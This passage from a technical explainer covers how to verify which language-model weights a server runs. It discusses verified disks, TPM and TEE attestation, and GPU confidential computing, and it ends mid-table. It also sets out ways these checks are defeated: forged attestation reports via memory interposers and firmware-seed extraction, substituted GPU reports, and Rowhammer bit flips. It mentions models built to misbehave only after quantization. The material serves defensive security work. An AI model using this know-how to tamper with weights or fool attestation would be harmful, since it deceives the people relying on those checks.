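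| fs-verity | Individual read-only files | Someone can replace a protected file with another |
| IMA | The files that a policy selects | Any file the policy omits |

dm-verity puts a Merkle tree over everything on the disk. With SHA-256 and blocks of 4 KB, each block of the tree holds 128 digests. The 140 GB of weights fill about 34 million blocks, and four levels of tree reduce these to a single 32-byte root digest. As with fs-verity, a program that tries to read an altered block gets an error. The tree also covers file names and folders, so an intruder cannot swap one shard for another.

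The root digest has to come from outside the protected disk, because an intruder with access to the disk could otherwise change a shard, rebuild the tree and replace the root to match. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that there is "no other authenticity beyond this point". The operator can put the root digest in startup settings that the boot process verifies, or have the kernel check a signature on it with a built-in key. The page recommends using dm-verity as part of a verified startup, which can be as simple as starting the machine from a known-good USB drive or CD.

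Some optional settings weaken the protection considerably. One makes the kernel record a corrupted block but let the read go ahead, so the model server would load the altered weights. Another saves time by checking each data block only the first time the machine reads it. This still catches changes made while the machine was off, but can miss changes made after that first read.

fs-verity detects only accidental damage when used alone, as the Linux kernel documentation acknowledges, because an intruder who replaces a protected shard can have the system build a tree for the new file. The operator can add a rule that every protected file must have a valid signature, but this doesn't stop an intruder from exchanging one signed file for another. The June version of a shard could take the place of the July version, for example. On the other hand, fs-verity checks data again whenever the machine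 rereads it from the disk, so it can catch malicious firmware inside the disk that returns the right bytes at first and different ones later.

IMA, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, can record the digest of each file that a program opens, or refuse access to any file that lacks a valid signature. Its policy can include data files, so it can cover the weights, which code signing leaves out. IMA normally has to hash a whole 4.6 GB shard before allowing access, but it can use the digest from fs-verity instead. An operator can also include its record of digests in a hardware-signed report for someone elsewhere to check.

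All three systems run inside the kernel, so none of them can stop an attacker who controls it. Such an attacker can skip the comparisons and display "valid", or let the checks pass and then change the weights in memory on their way to the GPU. Combining dm-verity with secure boot limits how long the attack lasts. The attacker cannot save a change to the protected disk without the kernel detecting it at the next start, so restarting the machine restores the genuine kernel and weights. However, the flaw that let the attacker in remains, and they may return.

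### A random challenge

A distant verifier might try to get around a dishonest machine by asking a question with an unpredictable answer. The verifier picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and demands

H(r ‖ weights)

The machine can't replay an old answer, because r is different each time. The verifier computes the expected value from its own genuine copy of the weights and compares it with the machine's answer.

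The nonce r has to come before the weights in the hash input. If r came last, the machine could hash the genuine weights once, save SHA-256's intermediate value and delete the files. It could then finish the calculation for any r almost instantly. With r at the beginning, it has to process all 140 GB for every challenge.

A correct answer proves that someone with access to the genuine weights did the calculation after receiving r, but not that the model server is using those weights, because the machine may keep a clean copy beside the altered one. If the attacker has changed one row of 16 KB, the machine needs to save only the original row, which it can insert at the right point while hashing the altered file. For a public model, it could also fetch the genuine shards from the hub or pass the challenge on to another machine.

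### Leaving no time or room to cheat

Software-based attestation is meant to fix this without special hardware. SWATT, a scheme for small, older devices, makes the device read its memory in a random order set by the challenge and combine what it reads into a checksum. The verifier also times the answer. To produce the right checksum, an altered device has to test before each read whether the address falls in the altered part, and fetch the saved original if it does. If an unaltered device takes 20 processor cycles per read and the test adds two, an answer that should take 10 seconds takes 11, and the verifier rejects it.

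Pioneer applies the idea to more complex processors. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, explains that Pioneer first computes a checksum over its own checking code, so that the verifier has some reason to trust what that code does next. *PowerAlert* (2017) describes a later extension that measures the time over a network. Another approach fills all the device's free memory with random data and includes that data in the checksum, which leaves nowhere to keep a clean copy.

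These schemes depend heavily on the verifier knowing the exact hardware and the fastest possible way to compute the checksum on it. They have no secret keys, so a faster machine could answer on the device's behalf unless the verifier is connected directly to the device. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented attacks on the leading schemes of the time. One technique was to compress the genuine program to free memory.

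El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) wrote that the earlier software techniques lacked concrete security guarantees. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) similarly says that SWATT and Pioneer set no formal limit on how much extra work an attacker can hide. It adds that an attacker on the machine can defeat them by replaying old answers, reordering the calculation or exploiting predictable regions of memory.

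Such a scheme looks particularly ill-suited to a server running a 70-billion-parameter model. Timing works on a small device because every extra step causes a noticeable delay. A server's processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and could probably test an address during the wait while adding almost no delay. Filling the memory is no easier, because the attacker needs only 16 KB. Two GPUs with 80 GB each would have about 20 GB to spare after loading the weights. The verifier would have to fill that space, and either fill the main memory and disks too or demand an answer too quickly for the machine to use them.

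### Reading the disk from a clean machine

A simpler remedy is to shut down the suspect server, connect its disk to a machine the attacker has never controlled, and hash the shards there. The altered kernel is not running, so it can't substitute a clean copy. Wheeler recommends this approach against a system that shows a clean file to anyone who reads it but runs a different one.

The operator should cut the power to the server, because an orderly shutdown gives an altered kernel time to write the original 16 KB back to the disk. Cutting the power may damage files that were being written, but it is safer. An inspector shouldn't announce a visit in advance, since that would also allow time to restore the original data.

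Starting the server from a clean USB drive is easier than removing the disk, but the server's own firmware still runs. On rented cloud servers, the operator can usually take a snapshot of a virtual disk and attach it to a different virtual machine without stopping the service. This avoids the suspect kernel but still relies on the cloud company, which controls the storage and both machines.

Malicious firmware in the disk is less likely, since it would have to return clean data to the clean machine and altered data to the server. The operator can guard against it by copying the shards to a new disk, hashing that copy on the clean machine and using the new disk in a freshly installed server. The server then reads the copy that passed the check instead of the old disk.

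For more assurance, the operator can ask several parties to hash the same copy. For example, an outside auditor and the operator's own security team might each use their own machine, their own SHA-256 program and a reference value they had obtained separately. An attacker would have to corrupt both checks, and might not know who was doing them. But if both teams downloaded the same checking tool, a single malicious release like Trivy's could affect both. Each team should also report its result separately to the person who will act on it, so that neither can change the other's.

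Even then, the operator has to trust the clean machine's processor, firmware and operating system or, if they use several machines, at least trust that an attacker has not corrupted all of them in the same way. They also have to trust the reference value and the people who carried the disk. Using different machines and people makes a successful deception much less likely but cannot rule it out.

A clean machine also can't inspect the weights that the server was using before it stopped. If an intruder had changed them only in GPU memory, turning off the power would have erased the evidence, and every shard on the disk would still match.

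## How does hardware attestation show which weights a machine has loaded?

Suppose the operator in the running example offers the 70-billion-parameter model to a hospital, which will send patient notes only to a server running the developer's July release. The operator can check the files against the developer's signature, but this doesn't show the hospital which model the server is running, because the operator could keep thirty genuine shards on a disk and run a different model. The hospital also can't take the disk away and hash it on a clean machine.

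Remote attestation gives the hospital evidence about a machine it doesn't control. Hardware in the server records what the server loaded and signs the record with a private key that the operator cannot extract. By default the record doesn't include the weights, so the hospital learns about them from it only if someone has arranged to include them.

### Registers that software can only extend

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and a set of registers, each of which holds one digest. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record startup. It can only extend them, which means that it gives the chip a measurement and the chip computes

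new = H(old ‖ measurement)

These registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. During startup, each program hashes the next one and extends a register before handing over control:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ digest of the boot loader)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ digest of the kernel)

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ digest of the model-loading program)

If an intruder replaces the kernel, the genuine boot loader puts the altered kernel's digest into R₂ before that kernel runs. The altered kernel can extend the register again, but to reach the expected R₃ it would need a measurement that combines with the wrong R₂ to give the right result. Finding such a measurement would be as hard as finding a SHA-256 preimage. An altered boot loader could record a false digest for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own digest. The chain therefore depends on the first code that runs, since nothing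 earlier can measure it.

Secure boot would refuse to start the altered kernel. A TPM lets it run, but the change shows up in the signed record.

The machine also keeps a log in ordinary memory, because a single digest does not reveal which programs went into it. The verifier hashes the log's entries in order and checks that the result matches the register's value. If someone has deleted or edited an entry, the values differ. In the same way, Linux's IMA can record the files that programs open. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a verifier can judge each entry by its path and digest, for example by rejecting any library version with a known flaw.

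### What the verifier checks

To get evidence from the server, the hospital sends a nonce and the chip returns

Sign(chip's private key, registers ‖ nonce)

The hospital's software then makes four checks.

| Check | What could succeed without it |
|---|---|
| The key's certificates lead back to the chip's maker | A program that imitates a chip and signs with its own key |
| The nonce is the one the hospital just sent | A genuine report replayed from before the attack |
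| The firmware version is acceptable | A report from old firmware whose known flaw lets an intruder falsify measurements |
| The register values match the expected ones | A genuine chip reporting truthfully that the software is wrong |

The expected values are often the hardest to obtain. The hospital can compute them itself if the server's software is open source and builds reproducibly, or if the finished software is public. Otherwise it has to accept them from the supplier. In that case, as Imamura points out, a successful check shows only that something with the digest the supplier gave is running.

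### TEEs on processors and GPUs

A TPM records how a machine started but does not protect its memory afterwards. On a rented server, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer, and could use it to change the memory of the operator's virtual machine.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments (TEEs) that hold an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading or changing it. It also measures the contents of that memory at launch. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how TDX reports this measurement. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor produces one with a message authentication code. A hardware-protected program on the same computer checks the code and signs the report with a key that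 Intel has certified. The untrusted hypervisor carries the report from the virtual machine to this program, but cannot change it without invalidating the code.

In both systems, the report includes a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data. TDX also provides runtime registers, which software can extend in the same way as a TPM's.

The 70-billion-parameter model also needs GPUs, which lie outside the processor's TEE. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. Each GPU derives an attestation key from a secret fixed in its hardware and measurements of its firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, the GPU's signed report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. Five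 certificates connect the key to NVIDIA. A verifier can use the report and certificates to confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the H100's generation.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the H100 GPU depends on a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), such as TDX or SEV-SNP, to protect the software that controls the GPU. The verifier therefore needs evidence about both the GPU and the TEE.

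*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes checking a TDX report and a GPU report together. But two valid reports don't by themselves show that the processor and GPU are working together, since a dishonest operator might supply a report from an unused GPU elsewhere. Chantasantitam and colleagues built software that closes this gap by requesting the GPU's evidence from inside the virtual machine and including it in the data that the processor's report covers.

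Splitting the example model across several GPUs makes it harder to protect the data they exchange. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100s do not protect NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs, so the GPUs have to exchange data securely through the host computer instead. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, so the operator would probably want it for a model of this size.

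### The weights missing from a standard report

Standard attestation measures the image from which the virtual machine starts, but the server normally reads the 140 GB of weights from a disk later. If an intruder has altered a shard on that disk, the launch measurement and the GPU's 64 records stay the same, so the hospital's four checks all pass and the server runs the altered model.

People often claim that attestation proves which model is running without showing that the measurement covers the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system in which the launch measurement includes the model's weights "or a verifiable pointer to sealed weights". A large model would have to use the pointer. The paper describes a design but not an implementation.

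Putting the weights into the image is rarely practical. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found that an image on their hardware could need several times its own size in memory, so they started a small image and sent the weights in afterwards.

### Binding the weights to the report

To include the weights' digest in the attestation evidence, the operator can put a loading program in the virtual machine's image, which is measured at launch. The program hashes the weights and either writes the digest to the report's free field or extends a runtime register with it. If an intruder replaced the program with one that reports the genuine digest for any file, the launch measurement would change. An ordinary server has no launch measurement to reveal that its checking program has been replaced.

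The disk is outside the TEE, so the loading program must not read a shard again after hashing it. It can copy one shard at a time into protected memory, hash it there and send that same copy to the GPU.

Software fills in the free field anew for each report, so a program that loaded one model and then another could list only the first. The program cannot remove a measurement from the runtime register, but it could fail to record the second model there. With either method, the hospital relies on the measured program to record every load.

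Alternatively, the operator can put the weights on a dm-verity disk and include the disk's root digest in the startup settings that the hardware measures. Imamura describes a similar chain for containers. At launch, the cloud computer puts the digest of a policy into a field of the report. The policy lists the digests of permitted container images, and measured software inside the virtual machine enforces the policy. If the operator packages the weights as a container image, the same chain should cover them.

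| | Hash at load | Verified disk |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine hashes the weights | Once, before it first uses them | Block by block, as it reads the disk |
| Where the digest appears | The report's free field or a runtime register | The measured startup settings |
| What a new release changes | The digest in the report | The expected startup measurement |
| How it relates to the developer's manifest | The program can compute the same file digests | Someone has to build the disk from the genuine files and compute its root |

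Hashing at load suits the hospital better because the hospital already has the developer's signed manifest. With a verified disk, the server would start faster because it would not have to hash everything first.

### From the developer's digest to the hospital's decision

The hospital prepares by checking the developer's signature on the July manifest, which lists the thirty shards, the tokenizer and the chat template. It computes one SHA-256 digest of the manifest's contents. The operator publishes the source of its server image, and a consultant rebuilds the image to work out the expected launch measurement. The hospital also needs current certificates and firmware information from Intel and NVIDIA. The rest happens on the server and over the network:

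1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor records its launch measurement.
2. The loading program checks the GPUs' reports and sets up encrypted connections to them.
3. It copies each shard into protected memory, hashes it and sends it to a GPU. It hashes the tokenizer and chat template too.
4. It lists all the files and digests in the manifest's format and computes the digest of that list.
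5. It generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
6. The hospital connects and sends a nonce.
7. The program requests a processor report whose free field contains

H(nonce ‖ manifest digest ‖ GPU reports ‖ public key)

The server sends the hospital the processor's report and the values that went into this hash. The hospital hashes the values again to confirm that the result matches the field, then checks each value. The table uses invented digests, cut to four characters, for a server where an intruder has changed the second shard.

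| Item | Expected | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor certificates and firmware | Valid and current | Valid and current | Pass |
| Nonce | 92d1 | 92d1 | Pass |
| Launch measurement | 7be2 | 7be2 | Pass |
| GPU reports | Genuine, confidential mode on | Genuine, confidential mode on | Pass |
| Manifest digest | 3c91 | d40f | Fail |

The hospital refuses to send its notes. If it had checked only the first four rows, it would have accepted the altered model.

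If everything had matched, the hospital would have encrypted the notes with the public key in the report. If the notes were not encrypted with that key, a dishonest operator could forward the nonce to an honest server, return that server's report, and read the notes on a different machine.

The hospital still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the loading program must contain no serious mistakes. As with a signature, a match does not show whether the July release gives good medical advice.

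### Tying an audit to a model's digest

If the developer keeps the weights secret, the hospital cannot examine them or compute their digest. It can still compare the digest in the server's report with that of a model an auditor has tested, but it has to trust the auditor that the tested model had that digest.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system for cases where the auditor may not see the weights and the developer may not see the test questions. The machine starts a TEE from a public image, and the TEE generates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer encrypts the model with the public key, and the auditor uses the same key to encrypt the test program and questions. Inside the TEE, the software decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the result in a log, with an attestation that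 contains the digests of the model and the test.

When the model is later deployed, another TEE downloads these attestations and hashes the model it receives. The TEE shuts down if the digest differs from the audited one. For every answer, it can give the user an attestation that links the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

According to the paper's text, the audit attestation binds the model and test to the result, but the line of pseudocode that creates the attestation signs only the two digests, not the result. If someone followed the pseudocode exactly, anyone could attach a different score to the resulting genuine attestation.

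The system can also attest a quantized copy. A TEE receives the full-precision weights, quantizes them and signs a statement containing the digests of the original and the copy. Someone who trusts the hardware and the measured quantization program can then accept the copy without repeating the quantization.

The attestation shows that the quantized copy came from the full model, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike. Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after quantization. The attestation therefore doesn't support Schnabl and colleagues' further suggestion that a developer could audit the quantized copy, deploy the full model and use the attestation to show that the audit is a valid approximation. The hospital should look for an audit of the exact version it will use.

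The system was tested on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, with a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on CPUs. The test used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
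| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself made the model only about 10 percent slower. Running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the other four-core setup because it required renting a larger machine. The paper lists the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor cores outside the enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

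On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on the GPU. Quantization probably explains much of the difference, since the same 4-bit model scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent in two setups without an enclave.

Using this hardware also requires considerable trust in Amazon, which supplies the enclaves and signs their reports. Imamura notes that Nitro relies on the hypervisor for isolation, unlike TDX and SEV-SNP. Results at this scale don't show that the system would handle 140 GB of weights. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead but did not test any.

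Even a perfect attestation of one audit gives no information about other audits. In Imamura's related design, a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. The remedy in that design is to have whoever relies on the results specify the tests in advance.

### Linking the model to each input and output

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested a similar chain of evidence with a confidential GPU. Their aim was to let several parties ask a model questions about private data without revealing the data to each other or to the server's operator. The parties can't watch the computation, so the system signs three linked records:

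model record = Sign(key, H(weights), nonce)

input record = Sign(key, H(input), nonce)

answer record = Sign(key, H(system prompt, input record, model record, output), nonce)

The system prompt is the standing instruction given to the model. Because the answer record includes the other two records, nobody can attach one model's answer to another model's digest. A verifier who doesn't know a private input can compare its hash with one its owner published earlier.

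The test machine used Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 with 94 GB of memory, and ran three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hashing a model at startup took between 58 and 65 seconds. If those models used two bytes per weight, hashing the 140 GB example at the same rate would take around nine minutes without parallel hashing. The system computes the digest only once and reuses it in every later answer record.

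Signing took very little time by comparison. In the first of three applications, measuring each answer and attesting it with the processor added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time. Duddu and He reduced this overhead about 24-fold by having the hardware certify a signing key once, keeping the private key inside the TEE and using it to sign later records. They could also combine several parties' results in a Merkle tree and attest only its root.

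These percentages are low partly because the system spends so much time on other work. Two further model runs check each answer for private information and rewrite it if necessary, and the check alone takes 8.6 seconds. In another application, the measurements and attestations took about 10 milliseconds per party, which would still be only about half a percent of the time taken by an ordinary two-second answer.

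The figures also exclude the overhead of running inside a TEE. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which this overhead is below 7 percent, far less than that of the processor-only enclaves in *Attestable Audits*.

The hospital could not compare this system's model digest directly with the developer's manifest, because the digest covers the original weights together with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that Duddu and He trained to make the model leak less. A verifier would need a reference digest for that combination. Like the other systems that hash weights at load, this one relies on the TEE to keep them unchanged afterwards.

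### Attesting how a model was made

Attestation can also cover how a model was produced. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system on TDX and an H100 that attests to training, fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, as well as to conversations with the finished model. Each attestation contains digests of an operation's inputs and outputs. A verifier could match one operation's output to the next one's input, and so trace a quantized copy back to the full-precision weights and then to the training data.

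Training data causes a problem that weights don't, because a dataset may be too large for protected memory and training software reads its records from an ordinary disk in random order. An ordinary hash would give a different digest for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a multiset hash, which can be updated one record at a time and gives the same digest for the same records in any order. They report less than 11 percent overhead for common operations.

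Atlas, a 2025 framework by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, also aims to cover a model's whole production. It combines signed records of each stage with trusted hardware and a transparency log. Sharif's draft standard proposes a similar chain, but the provider signs the records with its own keys and so could sign a false record of its training. With hardware attestation, the provider would have to run the measured program or defeat the hardware.

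### Devices that cannot hold the model

On phones and other small devices, the TEE may have far too little memory to hold the model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 32 MB as typical for TrustZone, the usual TEE on Arm processors. The system it describes runs the model outside the TEE and checks samples of it from inside. It is designed for device makers who want to stop resellers from replacing an approved model.

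Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts each layer of the model to add a watermark averaging 20 bits per layer. The watermark appears in a layer's output when the layer receives certain secret inputs. After every 100 tokens, the device's trusted execution environment (TEE) picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs the secret inputs through them and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model.

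The tests covered six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. Every watermarked layer passed, and every layer of the unmarked models failed. After four of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B were retrained, those four failed and the other 28 passed. After the whole model was retrained, every layer failed. The checks slowed the models by 8 to 9 percent on average. Running the whole model inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) one piece at a time made it several times slower.

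The system can miss an altered layer if the TEE doesn't sample it. If a model has L layers, an attacker has changed t of them and the TEE samples k each time, the chance of escaping r rounds is

[C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. For Qwen3 8B, an open model with 36 layers, the TEE samples four at a time.

| Altered layers | Chance of escaping one round | Chance of escaping ten rounds |
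|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 9% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report only the last row, assuming that an attacker would change about a tenth of the layers. An attacker who changed only one layer would go undetected in a 1,000-token conversation nearly a third of the time.

A changed layer can also pass when it is sampled, because the watermark is only about 20 bits read from the layer's output, and a small edit might leave them all intact. *AttestLLM* tests retraining, which changes many weights, but no edit as small as the single row in Liu and Tsai's experiment. That row was in the table that turns the model's final calculation into tokens. The sampling appears to leave out both this table and the tokenizer, because the layer counts in *AttestLLM* match the models' main layers alone.

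A stored SHA-256 digest of each layer would be a stricter test for changes than a watermark, which is more useful for showing that a model belongs to a particular maker.

The design also assumes that the device's operating system is trustworthy. A compromised one might give the TEE genuine layers while running different ones. Zhang and colleagues rely on verified startup and a hypervisor that monitors the model's memory to prevent this, so the watermark check is not enough by itself.

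*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling to cloud servers whose models exceed the TEE's memory. As the model runs, the provider saves the values passing between groups of layers and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks a group at random, so the provider can't tell in advance which one will be checked. A TEE loads that group's weights, checks their hashes and repeats its part of the calculation. The we hashes must match exactly, so the check catches even a small change in the sampled group's weights. The repeated calculation only has to agree within a tolerance for rounding. The customer learns of any problem after receiving the answer.

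## How can an attested machine still run altered weights?

The operator's server could still be running altered weights even if everything in its report matched when the hospital checked it. The report might be accurate but leave out something important, an attacker might have forged it, or someone might have changed the weights after the hardware signed the report.

### Accurate reports with gaps

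The most obvious gap is that a standard attestation report omits the weights, so the hospital has to require a report that includes their digest. The hospital also needs an expected digest from someone other than the operator, such as the one in the developer's signed manifest, because an operator who supplies both values can make them match for any model.

Even the launch measurement can be incomplete. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who showed that a malicious host could use these tables to insert code into the virtual machine's kernel, because the measurement doesn't cover the tables. Such code could alter the weights after the loading program had hashed them, and every value in the report would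 still be correct. The virtual machine could prevent this by measuring the tables before using them, or by refusing to run any program they contain.

The hospital also has to decide which firmware versions to accept. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious host corrupt the state of a protected virtual machine while it runs. AMD has released a fix, but the hospital benefits only if it rejects reports from machines without the fixed version, even when those reports are genuine.

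An attacker might run old firmware and have it report a newer version number. AMD designed its signing keys to prevent this. Each processor holds a secret root seed, s(255), and hashes it repeatedly:

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

In simplified form, firmware with version number v receives s(v) and derives its signing key from that value. It can compute the values for older versions by hashing again, but it would have to reverse the hash to compute s(v + 1). Version 7 therefore cannot sign a report as version 8, and the hospital can rely on the version number as long as nobody obtains the root seed.

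### Reports from another machine

A dishonest operator could also answer the hospital with a genuine report from a different server. The hospital can defeat this attack by encrypting the patient notes with the public key in the report.

GPU reports need a similar link to the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model application without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a GPU report from another computer. Including the GPU's evidence in the processor's report would normally prevent this, but Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report too.

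### Physical attacks that produce forged reports

With a real attestation key, the operator can run any model on an ordinary computer and sign a report containing the launch measurement and manifest digest that the hospital expects. All the hospital's checks then pass, and the operator can also read the patient notes.

Four physical attacks from 2024 and 2025 made such forgeries cheap. BadRAM uses a memory module that misreports its size to the processor. The other three use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the memory and the motherboard. Some of them target SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

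| Attack | Access and equipment | Products | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Forged reports |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer for DDR4 memory, under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged AMD reports, Intel SGX keys at risk |
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer for DDR4 memory, about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys at risk |
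| TEE.fail, 2025 | Interposer for DDR5 memory, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys extracted, so any SGX or TDX report can be forged |

The BadRAM figures come from De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), and the Battering RAM and WireTap figures come from Keysight (2025), an equipment maker. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and some companies had reassured users that physical attacks needed expensive laboratories.

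*TEE.fail* is the most serious of the four for the hospital, because it worked on recent servers and extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a press report that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. An operator who owns the server can do this.

Chuang and colleagues report extracting a signing key from ordinary encryption software inside an AMD virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Some summaries overstate this result. For example, a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as extracted. But Battering RAM had already produced false attestation reports on AMD servers with the older type of memory.

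The interposer attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the result with each write, but it protected at most 512 MB, while the server design supports up to 1 TB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

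### Software attacks on AMD processors

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software, without opening the server. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to install old firmware. A cloud company and an operator who owns the machine both have these. With the seed, an attacker can derive the signing key for every firmware version and sign a report that shows the newest one, whatever the machine is running. Requiring a minimum firmware version therefore no longer protects the hospital on that processor.

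AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is unconvincing, because AMD's protection against that flaw relied on customers checking the firmware version in the report, and Shen and Qin's attack lets someone forge that version. The flaw is also in code built permanently into the chip, so an update can't remove it. The hospital would be wise to refuse reports from Milan processors unless it trusts whoever controls the host.

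*Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another route, through the connections between parts of the processor. A malicious cloud host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The page for *Staleus*, another software-only attack, reports a 100 percent success rate and confirms the flaw on two newer EPYC processors. These attacks are within the scope of AMD's SEV-SNP, which is supposed to protect customers from a malicious host.

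### When "out of scope" is a good enough answer

Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper that described the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It added that an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory addresses. That mode probably does little against attackers who only read the encrypted data, as in *TEE.fail*.

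AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also state that the company plans no fixes because the attacks are out of scope. AMD has not applied this rule consistently. It added a check against BadRAM, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope. AMD may therefore choose to fix an out-of-scope attack, but it has not promised to.

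Whether the vendors' position is good enough for the hospital depends on who has physical access to the machine. If the operator, whom the hospital suspects, rents a server from a large cloud company, the operator cannot walk into the data centre and fit an interposer. The vendors' position is then reasonable, provided the hospital trusts the cloud company and its staff. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, warns that maintenance workers or a government could get the necessary access, and that the attack leaves no trace.

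The vendors' answer does not help when the operator owns the server. The operator has the same access as the researchers, as much time as they like, and a financial reason to spend $1,000 if the contract is worth more. The hospital wanted attestation because it did not trust the owner, but the vendors' assumption requires it to do so. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, where anyone can join from any location if their machine passes attestation.

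### Proving who holds the machine

An operator could rent a cloud server for show, extract a key from a second server at home, and use that key to sign the reports. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the report came from a processor in the cloud company's data centre.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple way to prove that the cloud company manages a given processor. Every current server TEE has an identifier unique to its processor, which appears in the report or in the chip maker's certificates. The cloud company signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it manages. The hospital does its usual checks, then confirms that the identifier in the evidence has such a certificate. A key stolen from the operator's own server fails this test because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which the cloud company never certified. If the company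 sells a server, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. Sakurai works for a company that specialises in this field, but has published the code so that others can test it. AMD and Intel also have their own versions, each of which works only with that maker's chips. AMD can issue a special signing key to cloud companies registered with it, and Intel lets owners sign statements about their own platforms.

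All these schemes move the hospital's trust to the organisation that vouches for the machine. They do not protect the hospital if a technician at that organisation fits an interposer, or if the organisation itself uses a software attack like Shen and Qin's.

### Bits that change in GPU memory

Weights can change in memory after a machine has produced a genuine and complete attestation report. The cause may be an ordinary hardware fault or a deliberate attack called Rowhammer, which rapidly and repeatedly accesses some rows of memory cells to disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there. Write permissions do not prevent this attack because the attacker never writes to the victim's memory.

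Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They found eight bits they could flip and tested four of them on five image-recognition models with two-byte weights. The table shows accuracy before and after one of these bits flipped.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
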